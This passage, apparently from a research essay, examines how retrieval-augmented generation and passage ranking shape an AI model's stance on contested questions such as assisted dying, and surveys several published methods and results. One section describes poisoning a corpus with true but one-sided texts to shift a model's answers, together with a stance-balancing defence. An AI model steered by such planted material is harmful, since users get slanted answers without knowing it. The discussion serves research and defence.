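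A further test suggests why the gain was small. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a summary of a respondent's answers to about 200 questions and asked it to predict that respondent's answers to others. Its predictions were correct 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% when given only the person's circumstances. The summary may have lost useful detail, but someone's general values seem to be a weak guide to what they think about a particular question.

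People who disagree with others like them will get the worst predictions. If the patient is a devout Catholic who has come to support assisted dying, the three closest respondents will probably oppose it, and the assistant will answer with a view the patient has already rejected. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the risks of profiling people by their demographics. They also suggest that NGOs could use the method to make models more persuasive by matching users' values, a use that a hospital should want to rule out.

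The survey also misses some of the people with most at stake. It samples adults in private households, which leaves out care home residents, and very ill people are less likely to give a long interview. Its answers are also getting old. Spain and New Zealand have legalised assisted dying since the fieldwork began, and attitudes there may have changed. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which also uses this survey, describes doubts about timeliness and representativeness as problems for the whole field.

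### Predicting an opinion and giving an answer

ValuesRAG prompts the model to answer as someone else, but its task is really to predict that person's answer. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) showed that the form of the request matters. They gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions without retrieval, using three versions of the prompt. They either mentioned the user's country, told the model to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

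They then measured how far the model's answer was from the spread of real answers from that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the distance was about 0.34 when the prompt didn't mention a country. It hardly changed when the prompt mentioned the user's country, but fell to 0.31 when the model played a person from that country and to 0.27 when the model made a prediction. Prediction gave the smallest distance for three of the four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three versions reduced the distance slightly, by about the same amount.

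An operator could use such a prediction honestly by presenting it as a prediction, for example by telling the patient that most people of their age and religion oppose assisted dying. But the patient asked whether assisted dying is permissible, and a statistic about similar people doesn't answer that question. If the assistant gives the predicted view as its own answer, the patient may mistake it for advice when it is closer to a guess about what they already think.

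### OG-MAR

ValuesRAG treats a respondent's values as one block of text. Its successor, OG-MAR, adds a map of how values relate to each other (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*). To build the map, experts wrote questions about pairs of topics, such as how religious belief might affect attitudes to science. A language model answered them after reading the profiles of 120 survey respondents, 20 from each of six regions. Experts then edited the proposed relations and removed those they found implausible.

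For each question, OG-MAR picks the relevant topics, retrieves a few relations between them and finds the five respondents most similar to the target person. A language model plays each respondent in turn, giving an answer and its reasoning. A separate model call, acting as judge, compares the reasoning and chooses one answer, counting votes only when the options are nearly tied.

The researchers tested both systems on 2,000 sampled items from the same six regions as before. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

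| Answering model | Question only | ValuesRAG | OG-MAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.0 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 63.2 |

OG-MAR's advantage over ValuesRAG ranged from half a point to almost seven points. With GPT-4o mini, OG-MAR scored lower than ValuesRAG on three of the six surveys. The scores also depend heavily on which items the researchers sample. ValuesRAG with GPT-4o mini scored 78% on the American survey in the ValuesRAG paper and 56% in the OG-MAR paper.

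The extra components give a few people more influence. The relations come from 120 of some 97,000 respondents, as interpreted by a language model and a group of experts, and the system applies them to everyone. A dissenting respondent among the five can still affect the result if the judge rates their reasoning as stronger. But the user gets a single answer, which may not show that the five disagreed.

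### Why accuracy favours the majority

Scoring by accuracy gives developers a reason to have their systems side with the majority every time. Suppose that a share *p* of people with the patient's profile oppose assisted dying, and that the system answers "oppose" with probability *s*. Its expected accuracy for that group is

$$A(s)=sp+(1-s)(1-p)$$

If *p* is above one half, *A* rises with *s*, so the best score comes from always answering "oppose". With *p* = 0.6, that strategy scores 60%, although it is wrong about every supporter. A system that answered "oppose" 60% of the time and "support" 40% of the time would reflect the group's division but score only 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%.

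Some researchers make the majority their target. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2024) picked survey answers to show a model as examples, aiming to align it with each country's dominant responses. That target leaves out minority views entirely. ValuesRAG took its measure of accuracy from that work but scores each respondent individually, so someone with a minority view at least appears in the results as an error.

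An assistant could get the best possible accuracy by giving every patient the majority's verdict, but every patient in the minority would have reason to object. This measure of accuracy is hard to reconcile with Stray's test of neutrality, under which people on each side should approve of an answer equally.

### Rules of thumb

Another kind of corpus consists of short moral rules. *IREA* (Han, Yeom and Kim, 2026) uses the term "normative RAG" for a system that retrieves such rules to help a model judge a situation. One of its rules is that you should consult your partner about major decisions that affect you both.

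Ordinary search has trouble matching rules with situations. Someone may describe, over several paragraphs, how a partner planned a holiday abroad without asking and used up the leave they had saved. A rule about consulting a partner shares few words with that story. IREA, the method Han and his co-authors propose, has GPT-4o mini rewrite both texts in the same form, with one part for the situation and one for the behaviour. It then compares embeddings of the rewritten texts.

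This rewriting improved retrieval in a test on 1,466 stories, each with one matching rule. IREA ranked the matching rule first for 35% of the stories, compared with 21% for a plain search. It ranked the rule in the top ten for 66%, compared with 49% for the plain search.

The rewriting step already involves a moral judgement. For each story, GPT-4o mini is prompted to identify the narrator's behaviour that "could be considered problematic from a normative perspective". If a patient describes asking a reluctant doctor for help to die, the model has to decide whether the request is the problem. A version that focused on the doctor's refusal instead could lead to different rules, and the patient would not see either version.

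The stories come from Scruples, a collection of real anecdotes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The answering model reads a story and the retrieved rules and must reply "right" or "wrong". Its reply counts as correct if it matches the forum's verdict. The researchers also ran a harder test, with 2,000 rules from a separate collection of posts. The table shows the accuracy of two models in per cent.

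| What the model received with the story | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Top rule from the separate collection | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Top ten rules from the separate collection | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Top rule from the stories' own rules | 67.9 | 71.8 |
| The rule written for that story | 79.0 | 86.2 |

The matching rules made a large difference, but a real system would not have them, because nobody writes a rule in advance for each user's story. The separate collection is closer to real use. One rule from it improved Qwen by about five points but made GPT-4o mini worse, and ten rules improved GPT-4o mini by little more than a point. Retrieved rules may therefore help models less when their unaided judgements already match the forum's fairly well, and current models are much stronger than either of these.

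It is also unclear whose judgement the matching rules reflect. Scruples has no rules, so the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each story. They do not print the prompt or say whether Claude saw the forum's verdict. If it did, the rules could pass that verdict on to the answering model in a more general form, and the high scores in the last row would be unsurprising. If it did not, the rules reflect Claude's own view of each story, and the scores show that Claude often agrees with the forum. In either case, a rule can take a side. One advises leaving a partner who refuses to trust you "despite your faithful behavior and honesty", which accepts the narrator's account of the relationship.

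The forum's voters chose to take part, and they write in English about other people's domestic quarrels. They are probably younger and more Western than the world's population. The separate collection of rules came from the same forum, so it does not test whether the method works with another group's norms. The verdict is the majority's side, so a story that divided voters almost evenly can count the same as one on which nearly everyone agreed.

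Han and his co-authors also tested models on NormAd, a set of questions about whether behaviour is socially acceptable in a named country. Giving Qwen the top retrieved rule raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%. NormAd's rules fit their stories more directly, and the researchers removed the neutral cases. A country's prevailing custom may help a visitor decide how to behave as a guest, but a single rule for each country on assisted dying would hide the disagreement among its people.

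A rule can also mislead the model even when it is on the right subject. In one story, the narrator secretly read a partner's messages. IREA retrieved a rule about leaving someone who repeatedly violates your privacy, and the model wrongly concluded that the narrator had behaved well. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the situation-and-behaviour form may not capture conflicts between rules or which rule takes priority. This leaves the hospital with the same problem as a list of written principles would, because the model still has to weigh conflicting rules.

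### Past decisions as precedents

Courts in some countries deal with vague laws partly by following precedents, which are earlier decisions in similar cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) applied this idea to decisions by people and by language models. Their system retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one, and a person or a model marks each as relevant or not. The system then adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases. For example, if moderators removed the comment in four of six relevant cases, the system removes the new comment. If there is a tie, it follows the decision in the most similar case.

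The researchers tested this with five groups. Three were the Reddit forums r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where the task was to predict whether moderators would keep or remove a comment. The r/AmItheAsshole test therefore did not involve judging who was in the wrong. The other two groups were people who had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group had often seen toxic posts but never been targeted, and the other had both often seen them and been targeted.

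Compared with written guidelines, such as each forum's published rules, precedents improved a language model's accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the groups. On r/AmItheAsshole the gain was 10.6 points, which was not statistically significant. People who used the same method gained 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups, though some of these tests were small. The one for r/Coronavirus used a single batch of ten comments.

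These gains show that past decisions contain information the guidelines leave out. Moderators often follow unwritten norms, which a model can learn from examples. But the forum tests used moderators' actual decisions as the correct answers, so a system that copied an unfair habit of theirs would score well.

Chen and Zhang also tested whether the precedents had to be binding. After marking the relevant cases, the human participants gave their own decision, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. The benefit apparently came from having to follow similar cases, not just from reading them. On r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines.

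The researchers could not fit all the precedents into one prompt, so they did not run this comparison with a language model. Even a binding rule would leave a model some discretion, because the prompt shows it each past decision while it is deciding whether the case is relevant. A model that tends to favour removing a comment could mark more of the removals as relevant. The final count would then look like the moderators' judgement, even though the model's own leaning had affected it. Whether this happened is unknown, but anyone with the list of selected cases could look for it.

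Minority views are poorly represented in the toxicity ratings. The researchers treated the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number, as the correct score for a post. If half of a group rates a post 1 and the other half rates it 5, the correct score is 3, which nobody gave. The researchers had also planned to include people who had neither seen nor been the target of toxic posts, but dropped this group because they found no participants for it.

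A hospital might use the past decisions of its ethics committee as precedents. These would suit questions about a particular patient better than the general question of whether assisted dying is ever permissible. If the committee has always refused requests from psychiatric patients, a system bound by those precedents will probably refuse the next one, because it treats each earlier decision as correct. The committee itself could change its mind. Patients whose cases never reached the committee would have no influence on the outcome.

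### Assembling a repository of cases

Moderators leave a record of thousands of decisions, but many subjects have no such record. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to create one, using requests for legal advice as their example. They began with 33 cases, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to follow.

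To find out which details matter, the researchers next held six online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers from the United States and Britain. For the game company, the experts wanted to know whether any users were children, which states it operated in and what kind of data it collected. GPT-4 then wrote variations of a case that differed in one such detail, for example whether the company's advertisers also collected data.

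Under the proposal, crowd workers drawn from the public see a case with five possible types of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, or a follow-up question. They rate how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm them or someone else who asks the same question. They can also correct the cases, which GPT-4 wrote. The researchers had not yet decided how many judgements would be enough.

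The precedents would therefore show how an AI system should respond, but would not settle the moral question. This may be an advantage for a hospital, because people who disagree about assisted dying might still agree that an assistant should ask whether the patient is in distress before it discusses the law.

The experts have more influence than their number suggests, because the details they name determine which variations the public judges. If the hospital invited only doctors, they might concentrate on prognosis and mental capacity. Disability campaigners might ask whether the patient has adequate care at home, or whether relatives are pressuring the patient. Without those campaigners, the repository might contain no cases that differ in these respects, and crowd workers would have to think of them themselves.

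### People who agree for different reasons

Records of verdicts usually leave out people's reasons. For their Re3Culture dataset, described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected both from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed standard questionnaires about their values, wrote principles for particular topics and responded to realistic situations, stating which values they had put first. The dataset includes responses to more than 6,000 such questions.

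The researchers found that people with different value priorities can give similar answers. Suppose two people tell a hospital that assisted dying should stay illegal. One believes nobody may intentionally end an innocent life. The other accepts that a patient may choose to die, but fears that families will put pressure on disabled relatives. A survey or a set of precedents would treat their verdicts as the same. If a proposal to legalise assisted dying included an independent check for pressure from relatives, the second person might support it, while the first would still object. A system that had stored only their verdicts could not predict this difference.

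Participants' answers to general questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in a concrete situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Someone may rate personal freedom highly in a survey and still put family duty first when a parent is dying. The finding fits ValuesRAG's modest results.

Yao and colleagues also found that limiting the data to some subgroups of a community changed the estimate of its values. When language models simulated members of a community, the models' answers varied less than real people's and resembled some subgroups more than others. An operator who fills gaps in a corpus with simulated opinions may therefore make the minority look smaller than it is.

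Re3Culture's participants cover a range of ages, regions and ethnic groups, but the researchers do not claim that the sample matches the national populations. GPT-5.2 also screened the candidate questions before any participant saw them. The researchers dropped, among others, questions for which models prompted to answer as people from different cultures gave much the same answers. Participants may therefore never have been asked about disagreements that the models' answers did not show.

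## How search and ranking select what the model sees

The model reads only the few passages the retriever ranks highest. Most of these can come from one side of a question even when the operator has collected texts evenly from every side.

### A balanced corpus with a one-sided top five

Suppose the hospital's corpus contains ten texts on whether assisted dying is permissible, five permissive and five opposing. When the patient asks the question, the retriever gives the texts these similarity scores.

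| Stance of the texts | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Permissive (+1) | 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77, 0.71 |
| Opposing (−1) | 0.78, 0.74, 0.73, 0.72, 0.70 |

If the system passes on the top five, the model receives four permissive texts and one opposing text. The mean stance of the corpus is 0, but the mean stance of the passages is

$$\frac{4\times(+1)+1\times(-1)}{5}=+0.6$$

The permissive texts score only 0.044 higher on average. The cut-off exaggerates this difference because a text just below it is excluded entirely. If the second-best opposing text had scored 0.78 instead of 0.74, it would have replaced the permissive text at 0.77, and the mean stance would have been +0.2.

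The number of passages retrieved also affects which views the model sees. With three, the model would see only permissive texts, and with eight it would see four from each side. A builder might choose three to save money, without thinking of it as a moral decision.

### Why one side scores higher

The wording of a question can favour one side. For *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts and searched it with queries that asked for neither side. Depending on the retriever, 55% to 66% of the relevant texts found were supporting. The queries still contained the claim under debate, for example that schools should allow military recruitment, and supporting texts may resemble the claim more than opposing texts do.

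In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) found that when the query stated one side's view, retrievers returned more texts that agreed with it, and reversing the claim shifted the results the other way. They call this "retriever sycophancy". Even with the best retriever, the top five passages covered every perspective for only about 40% of questions. When several retrievers searched a large collection of web pages, their combined top 100 results covered every perspective for 89% of questions, so the missing views were mostly in the corpus.

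Newer retrievers also respond to signs of who is asking. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, used a news collection with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. They wrote 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same aspect of the same story, but one was worded as a left-leaning person might ask it and the other as a right-leaning person might. All six retrievers returned more articles from the asker's side. The effect was small, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article in the top ten for a right-leaning one in every four to nine pairs. Most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for the two sides' different vocabulary, so removing loaded words from a patient's question might not help much.

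In a second experiment, closer to the hospital's situation, Tang and colleagues searched about 112,000 doctors' replies to patients' questions. When they rewrote the questions with features of African American Language, every retriever ranked the doctor's original reply lower. Translating such questions into mainstream English did not close the gap. The artificial rewriting may exaggerate the effect, but questions patients had actually written showed a gap in the same direction.

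A text's form can also affect its rank. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier findings that retrievers often respond to a text's length and to where terms appear in it, and that they favour formal writing. Some of this comes from training. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), retrievers became best at finding evidence where it had appeared in their training texts, whether near the beginning, middle or end. If the hospital's permissive texts are formal journal articles and its opposing texts are pastoral letters that reach their point late, the articles could rank higher for reasons unrelated to their arguments.

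### How a biased embedding model can offset a biased language model

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied how bias in the embedding model combines with bias in the language model. Their political test had 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. The retriever passed only the highest-ranked document to the language model. The researchers scored documents and answers from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative).

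The original embedding model scored −0.43. This figure describes the documents the model retrieved, so it includes any lean in the corpus. Without retrieval, the two Gemma language models scored −0.14 and 0, and the other four language models scored between −0.81 and −0.89. With retrieval, those four moved to about −0.5.

Kim and his co-authors then trained the embedding model to retrieve more conservative documents. By varying the training, they produced versions that ranged from liberal to conservative, and they tested 20 of them with each language model. The results roughly followed a straight line:

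$$R_b=s\,E_b+L_b+\varepsilon$$

Here *R*ᵦ is the lean of the whole system's answers, *E*ᵦ is the lean of the embedding model, and *L*ᵦ is the lean of the language model without retrieval. The sensitivity *s* is how much a change in the embedding model's lean changes the lean of the answers, and it depends on how far the language model follows the retrieved passages. The last term, *ε*, covers everything else, such as the quality of the documents.

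For most of the language models, answers averaged zero only when the embedding model leaned conservative. The required lean was +0.40 for the smallest Llama model, +0.53 for Mistral, and only +0.04 for the largest Llama model, although that model scored −0.81 without retrieval. The equation can fit this last result only if *ε* is large, so the two measured leans would have predicted it poorly.

If the language model were permissive by default, a search vendor could use this method for the hospital, training the embedding model to rank opposing texts higher until the answers balanced. But the balance would depend on the particular language model, so an update from the laboratory could upset it. Patients who followed the citations would also find mostly opposing texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to choose the right embedding model before deployment and that they considered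 only two sides.

A neutral retriever doesn't guarantee balanced answers either, because the language model's own lean may remain. In both cases, someone has to decide that zero lean is the right target.

### True but one-sided documents

Someone who wants to influence the answers can add texts to the corpus. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of adding texts that are true but argue for only one side. The study used 210 controversial questions on 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. One version of the corpus had extra supporting texts and the other had extra opposing ones. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added texts against the sources supplied with them. After review, they found every verifiable claim supported, so a fact-check would have offered little protection.

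A separate language model judged whether each answer was for the proposal, neutral or against it. The stance score is the average of these judgements:

$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}v(a_q),\qquad v(a_q)\in\{+1,0,-1\}$$

*Q*′ is the set of questions that received a usable answer, and *v*(*a*_q) is the stance of the answer to question *q*. The researchers left out refusals and blocked answers because counting them as neutral would have made the system look more balanced. A score of +0.37 means the share of answers in favour exceeds the share against by 37 percentage points.

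In the main comparison, added texts made up an average of 18.9% of the debate texts on each topic, but less than 1% of the whole collection. All four models leaned towards the side with the added texts. Their scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 when those texts were supporting, and from −0.10 to −0.42 when they were opposing.

Yang and colleagues tested a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.8, with different amounts of added supporting texts. It scored +0.04 with none, +0.12 when they made up 6.4% of a topic's debate texts, and +0.37 when they made up 18.9%. Even at 18.9%, fewer than two of the five passages the model received were added ones, on average.

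The test conditions probably made the models easier to influence. Their instructions were to answer only from the retrieved documents and not to call the evidence insufficient. But the hospital might well instruct its model to answer only from retrieved documents too.

A score near zero can also mislead, because a system that firmly supported half of the proposals and firmly opposed the rest would score zero without giving a single balanced answer. The sign of the score depends on how the question is worded. Opposition to assisted dying counts as −1 if the question is whether to allow it and +1 if the question is whether to ban it.

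### Two supporting, two opposing and one neutral

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that selects passages by stance. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked texts as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system takes the best two supporting texts, the best two opposing and the best neutral one. If it can't fill a category, it searches down the ranking to position 50, then fills any remaining place with the highest-ranked text left. It also adds an instruction warning the model that the documents may be unbalanced.

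The table shows the four models' stance scores at the 18.9% level, without the remedy and with it.

| Model | Supporting texts added: without | With | Opposing texts added: without | With |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

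For Claude Opus 4.8, the remedy moved the score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero, depending on the amount and direction of the added texts. The reductions at the lowest level of added texts, 6.4%, could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the choice of passages. With supporting texts at 18.9%, the instruction alone lowered the score from +0.373 to +0.256, passage selection alone lowered it to +0.153, and both together lowered it to +0.024.

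A more familiar way to vary search results is to penalise passages that resemble those already chosen, but five passages can use different words and arguments and still agree. With opposing texts added, this method left Claude Opus 4.8 at −0.148, compared with +0.038 for selection by stance, even though it selected slightly fewer of the added texts. With supporting texts added, the difference between the methods was too small to be clear.

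The remedy would not fully balance the hospital's ten texts, because none of them is neutral. The system would take the permissive texts at 0.82 and 0.80 and the opposing ones at 0.78 and 0.74, then fill the fifth place with the permissive text at 0.79, giving a mean stance of +0.2. The same problem arose in 10 of the study's 420 cases, all about birth control or standardised tests.

The classifier can also mislabel a text. On a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two texts as opposing because they used harsh language, but they were criticising online voting and supported the machines. The selection was meant to be balanced but contained four supporting texts and none against. The classifier might make the same mistake with an essay that supports assisted dying by condemning a ban as cruel.

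### Opinion-aware retrieval

In April 2026, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues at Amazon proposed a different target in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They argue that when people disagree, the passages should reproduce the spread of opinion in the corpus. Their system, Opinion-Aware RAG, uses a language model to label each text before anyone searches it. The labels record the topics, the feelings expressed about them, the strength of those feelings and some facts about the author. If a text covers several topics, the system indexes each separately.

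The researchers measure success with the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. For stances between −1 and +1, it is

$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_{-1}^{1}\left|F_P(x)-F_Q(x)\right|\,dx$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of texts with a stance of *x* or lower. In the hospital example, half the corpus is opposing but only a fifth of the top five is. The two functions therefore differ by 0.3 across a range of length 2, which gives a distance of 0.6.

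If the corpus had eight permissive texts and two opposing ones, a top five with four permissive passages and one opposing would match it exactly, with a distance of 0. A top five with two permissive passages, two opposing and one neutral would be 0.6 away, as far from this corpus as the one-sided top five was from the balanced one. Yang's remedy would correct the 4–1 selection even though it gets a perfect score on Agrawal's measure.

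Opinion-Aware RAG uses the labels to help the search find a wider range of texts, but does not enforce such proportions. In tests on a forum for online sellers and on reviews of three hotels, the distance between the retrieved texts and the corpus fell by 18% to 48%. Five of the researchers' colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum and preferred the new system's in 79.2% of them.

Hotel reviews give some idea of what guests think because each review is roughly one guest's opinion. The texts in a medical ethics collection don't represent the views of the public or doctors in this way. The collection may contain eight permissive essays because the publisher's editors like them, or because one philosopher writes a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may be a biased sample. Matching the spread of opinion in the corpus also offers no protection against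 added texts, since they change that spread.

### Equal shares, proportional shares and quality

Yang's remedy is to give each side equal space. Agrawal and colleagues defend "representation proportional to prevalence", partly because equal space could amplify fringe views. An operator could also choose passages by quality, regardless of how many people agree with them. Each rule rests on a value judgement. An operator who gives each side equal space assumes that the patient should hear each case before deciding. Proportional space gives more weight to views that more people hold, and selecting by quality gives the most influence to whoever grades the texts.

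The rules for selecting passages give different results when expert opinion is lopsided. Some laws allow assisted dying only for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. Suppose a patient asks whether doctors can predict this reliably, and nine in ten specialists think they can't. Retrieving two passages from each side would make the specialists look evenly divided. Splitting five passages in proportion would give 4.5 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority, so rounding would either remove the minority or double its share. Quality is probably the best guide here, because researchers can compare predictions with what happened to the patients. The graders would still have to choose between, say, a large study of many illnesses and a small study of the patient's own illness.

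The case for quality is weaker when the lopsided view is about a moral question. Suppose nine in ten medical ethicists think assisted dying is permissible for the terminally ill. There is no accepted way to check whether they are right, and palliative care doctors or theologians might divide differently, so a proportional rule would depend on who counts as an expert. Graders could mark down factual errors and bad logic, but a grader who believes that nobody may intentionally kill will probably find arguments from that premise stronger. Equal shares seem easier to defend here, provided the answer also includes how the ethicists divide.

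When a question has more than two sides, what counts as an equal share depends on how the positions are grouped. People may accept assisted dying only for terminal illness, for any unbearable physical illness, for psychiatric illness as well, or not at all. If the hospital treats the first three positions as one supporting side, opponents get two of the five passages. If it treats all four separately, opponents get one, and one passage is left over.

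Proportional shares need a rounding rule, and electoral systems use several. The table divides five passages according to invented figures for public opinion. The largest-remainder method gives each position the whole-number part of its exact share, then gives the leftover places to the positions with the largest fractions. The D'Hondt method awards places one at a time. It divides each position's share by one more than the number of places that position already has, and gives the next place to the position with the highest result.

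| Position on assisted dying | Public support | Largest remainder | D'Hondt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal illness only | 45% | 2 | 3 |
| Any unbearable physical illness | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Psychiatric illness as well | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 20% | 1 | 1 |

The method determines whether the patient hears the case for including psychiatric illness. Weighting by quality avoids both the list of sides and the rounding, but the five best texts might all defend the same position. If most of the careful research comes from places that allow assisted dying only for terminal illness, the case for that restriction would have an advantage.

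Another goal is to include every position at least once. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, trained a ranking program to prefer passages that add a viewpoint the selection does not yet contain. When the selection was limited to about 1,000 tokens, ordinary ranking by embedding similarity covered an average of 86% of the viewpoints in four datasets. Penalising similarity between passages raised this to 92%, and the new program reached 96%. On a survey question about corruption, the similarity penalty selected several passages for three viewpoints but none from people who saw no corruption.

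Two of the four datasets had only six test questions each, and Duan and colleagues evaluated the passages but not the answers a model would write from them. Their goal would suit the patient's question, since all four positions fit into five passages. But it would give a view held by one person in a hundred the same guaranteed place as the majority's, and it requires someone to list the viewpoints first.

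Research on voting offers a way to do without that list. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version of proportional representation that places people and their representatives at points in a space and defines fairness by the distances between them. A hospital that applied this to passages would have to choose how to measure the distance between two moral views. If it used embeddings, the obvious choice, an essay for assisted dying could be placed close to an essay against it.

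## How far the model follows the passages it is given

Two language models given the same question and the same five passages can reach different conclusions. Each combines the passages with its default stance, and how much weight it gives them depends on the model, the subject and the operator's instructions.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Write *b* for the model's default stance, *p* for the mean stance of the passages, *a* for the stance of the answer and *w* for the weight on the passages, between 0 and 1. Then

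$$a=(1-w)\,b+w\,p$$

This is only an illustration, and real models depart from it. Suppose the hospital's model has a default of −0.2, slightly against assisted dying, and receives the one-sided top five passages from the earlier example, with a mean of +0.6. If *w* is 0.25, the answer is 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. The patient would see a balanced answer, although the model and the passages lean in opposite directions. If *w* is 0.75, the answer is +0.40.

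### The swap test

An operator can estimate *w* by replacing the passages with ones at −0.6 and asking the question again. With a weight of 0.75, the answer moves from +0.40 to −0.50. That is a change of 0.90, while the passages changed by 1.2, and 0.90/1.2 gives back 0.75. In general,

$$w=\frac{a_1-a_2}{p_1-p_2}$$

The default cancels out, so the operator doesn't need to know it, but can calculate it to check the formula. Because the two sets of passages are equally far from zero on opposite sides, the midpoint of the answers (−0.05) should equal (1 − *w*) times the default, which makes the default −0.05/0.25 = −0.2. If the model's stance without passages is clearly different from −0.2, the formula doesn't describe the model.

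The operator can then keep the original passages and swap the model. A second model with the same weight of 0.75 but a default of +0.4 would answer +0.55 instead of +0.40. Changing the model moves the answer by 0.15 and changing the corpus moves it by 0.90, so the answer mostly reflects the judgement of whoever chose and ranked the texts. With a weight of 0.25, changing the model would move the answer more than changing the corpus, by 0.45 compared with 0.30.

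Real models differ in how much weight they give the passages as well as in their defaults, so the operator should run both models with each set of passages and with none. Two models with the same default and weight give the same answer, which can make it look as if the model contributed nothing when both lean the same way.

If outsiders had been able to see the passages, they could have used this test to find out whether Truth Search AI contradicted Trump because of its conservative sources or because of the model's training.

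### MILLSTONE

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) is the closest thing to a swap test on many issues. It uses 107 disputed issues and about a thousand arguments from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website about American debates. Models had to choose between two positions under four conditions: no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers for each side. Each condition used six neutral wordings of the question, half with the positions in reverse order, and 15 runs of each wording.

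Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered all the questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini answered only ten, chosen because the first five models disagreed strongly about them.

The defaults were often strong. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers without arguments took the same side. One of the issues was medical aid in dying, which an average of 98.9% of the five models' answers supported and 0.7% opposed, giving a default of about +0.98. If the hospital used such a model and chose only opposing texts, then under the formula *w* would have to be about one half before the answer stopped leaning in favour. The forced choice probably makes the default look more extreme than it would in ordinary use, where a model can set out both sides.

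On other issues, even models from the same company had opposite default stances. Claude 3.5 Haiku supported school uniforms in every answer, while Claude Opus 4 supported them in 16.7% of its answers. An operator who switches to a newer or cheaper model may therefore change the default stance without meaning to.

On average, all nine models moved towards the arguments they were given. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues allow a rough swap test. Without arguments, its answers were evenly split, so its default stance was 0. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for removal, and opposed removal in 97.2% of answers when given only arguments against. If the other 2.8% favoured removal, its stance went from +1 to −0.94 as the passages went from +1 to −1. The weight on the passages is then about 0.97, which means they determined its stance almost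 entirely.

The same example shows how the formula can fail. Three arguments for removal and one against have a mean of +0.5, so the formula predicts an answer of about +0.49, but Haiku's answers came to about +0.87. With one argument for removal and three against, they came to −0.19 instead of the predicted −0.49. A lone argument for removal evidently had more influence than a lone argument against it.

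Llama 3.1 405B departed further from the formula on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. It opposed the law in every answer when given only opposing arguments, but in 6.7% of answers when given one supporting argument and three opposing ones. The mean of the passages moved by only 0.5, so under the formula the answer could move by at most 0.5. If the remaining answers supported the law, the answer moved by almost 1.9. The model may have supported the law by default and needed only one supporting argument to return to that position.

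In a few cases, a model's position shifted in the opposite direction to the arguments it was given. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a ban on TikTok after seeing only arguments against one, which no weight between 0 and 1 can produce.

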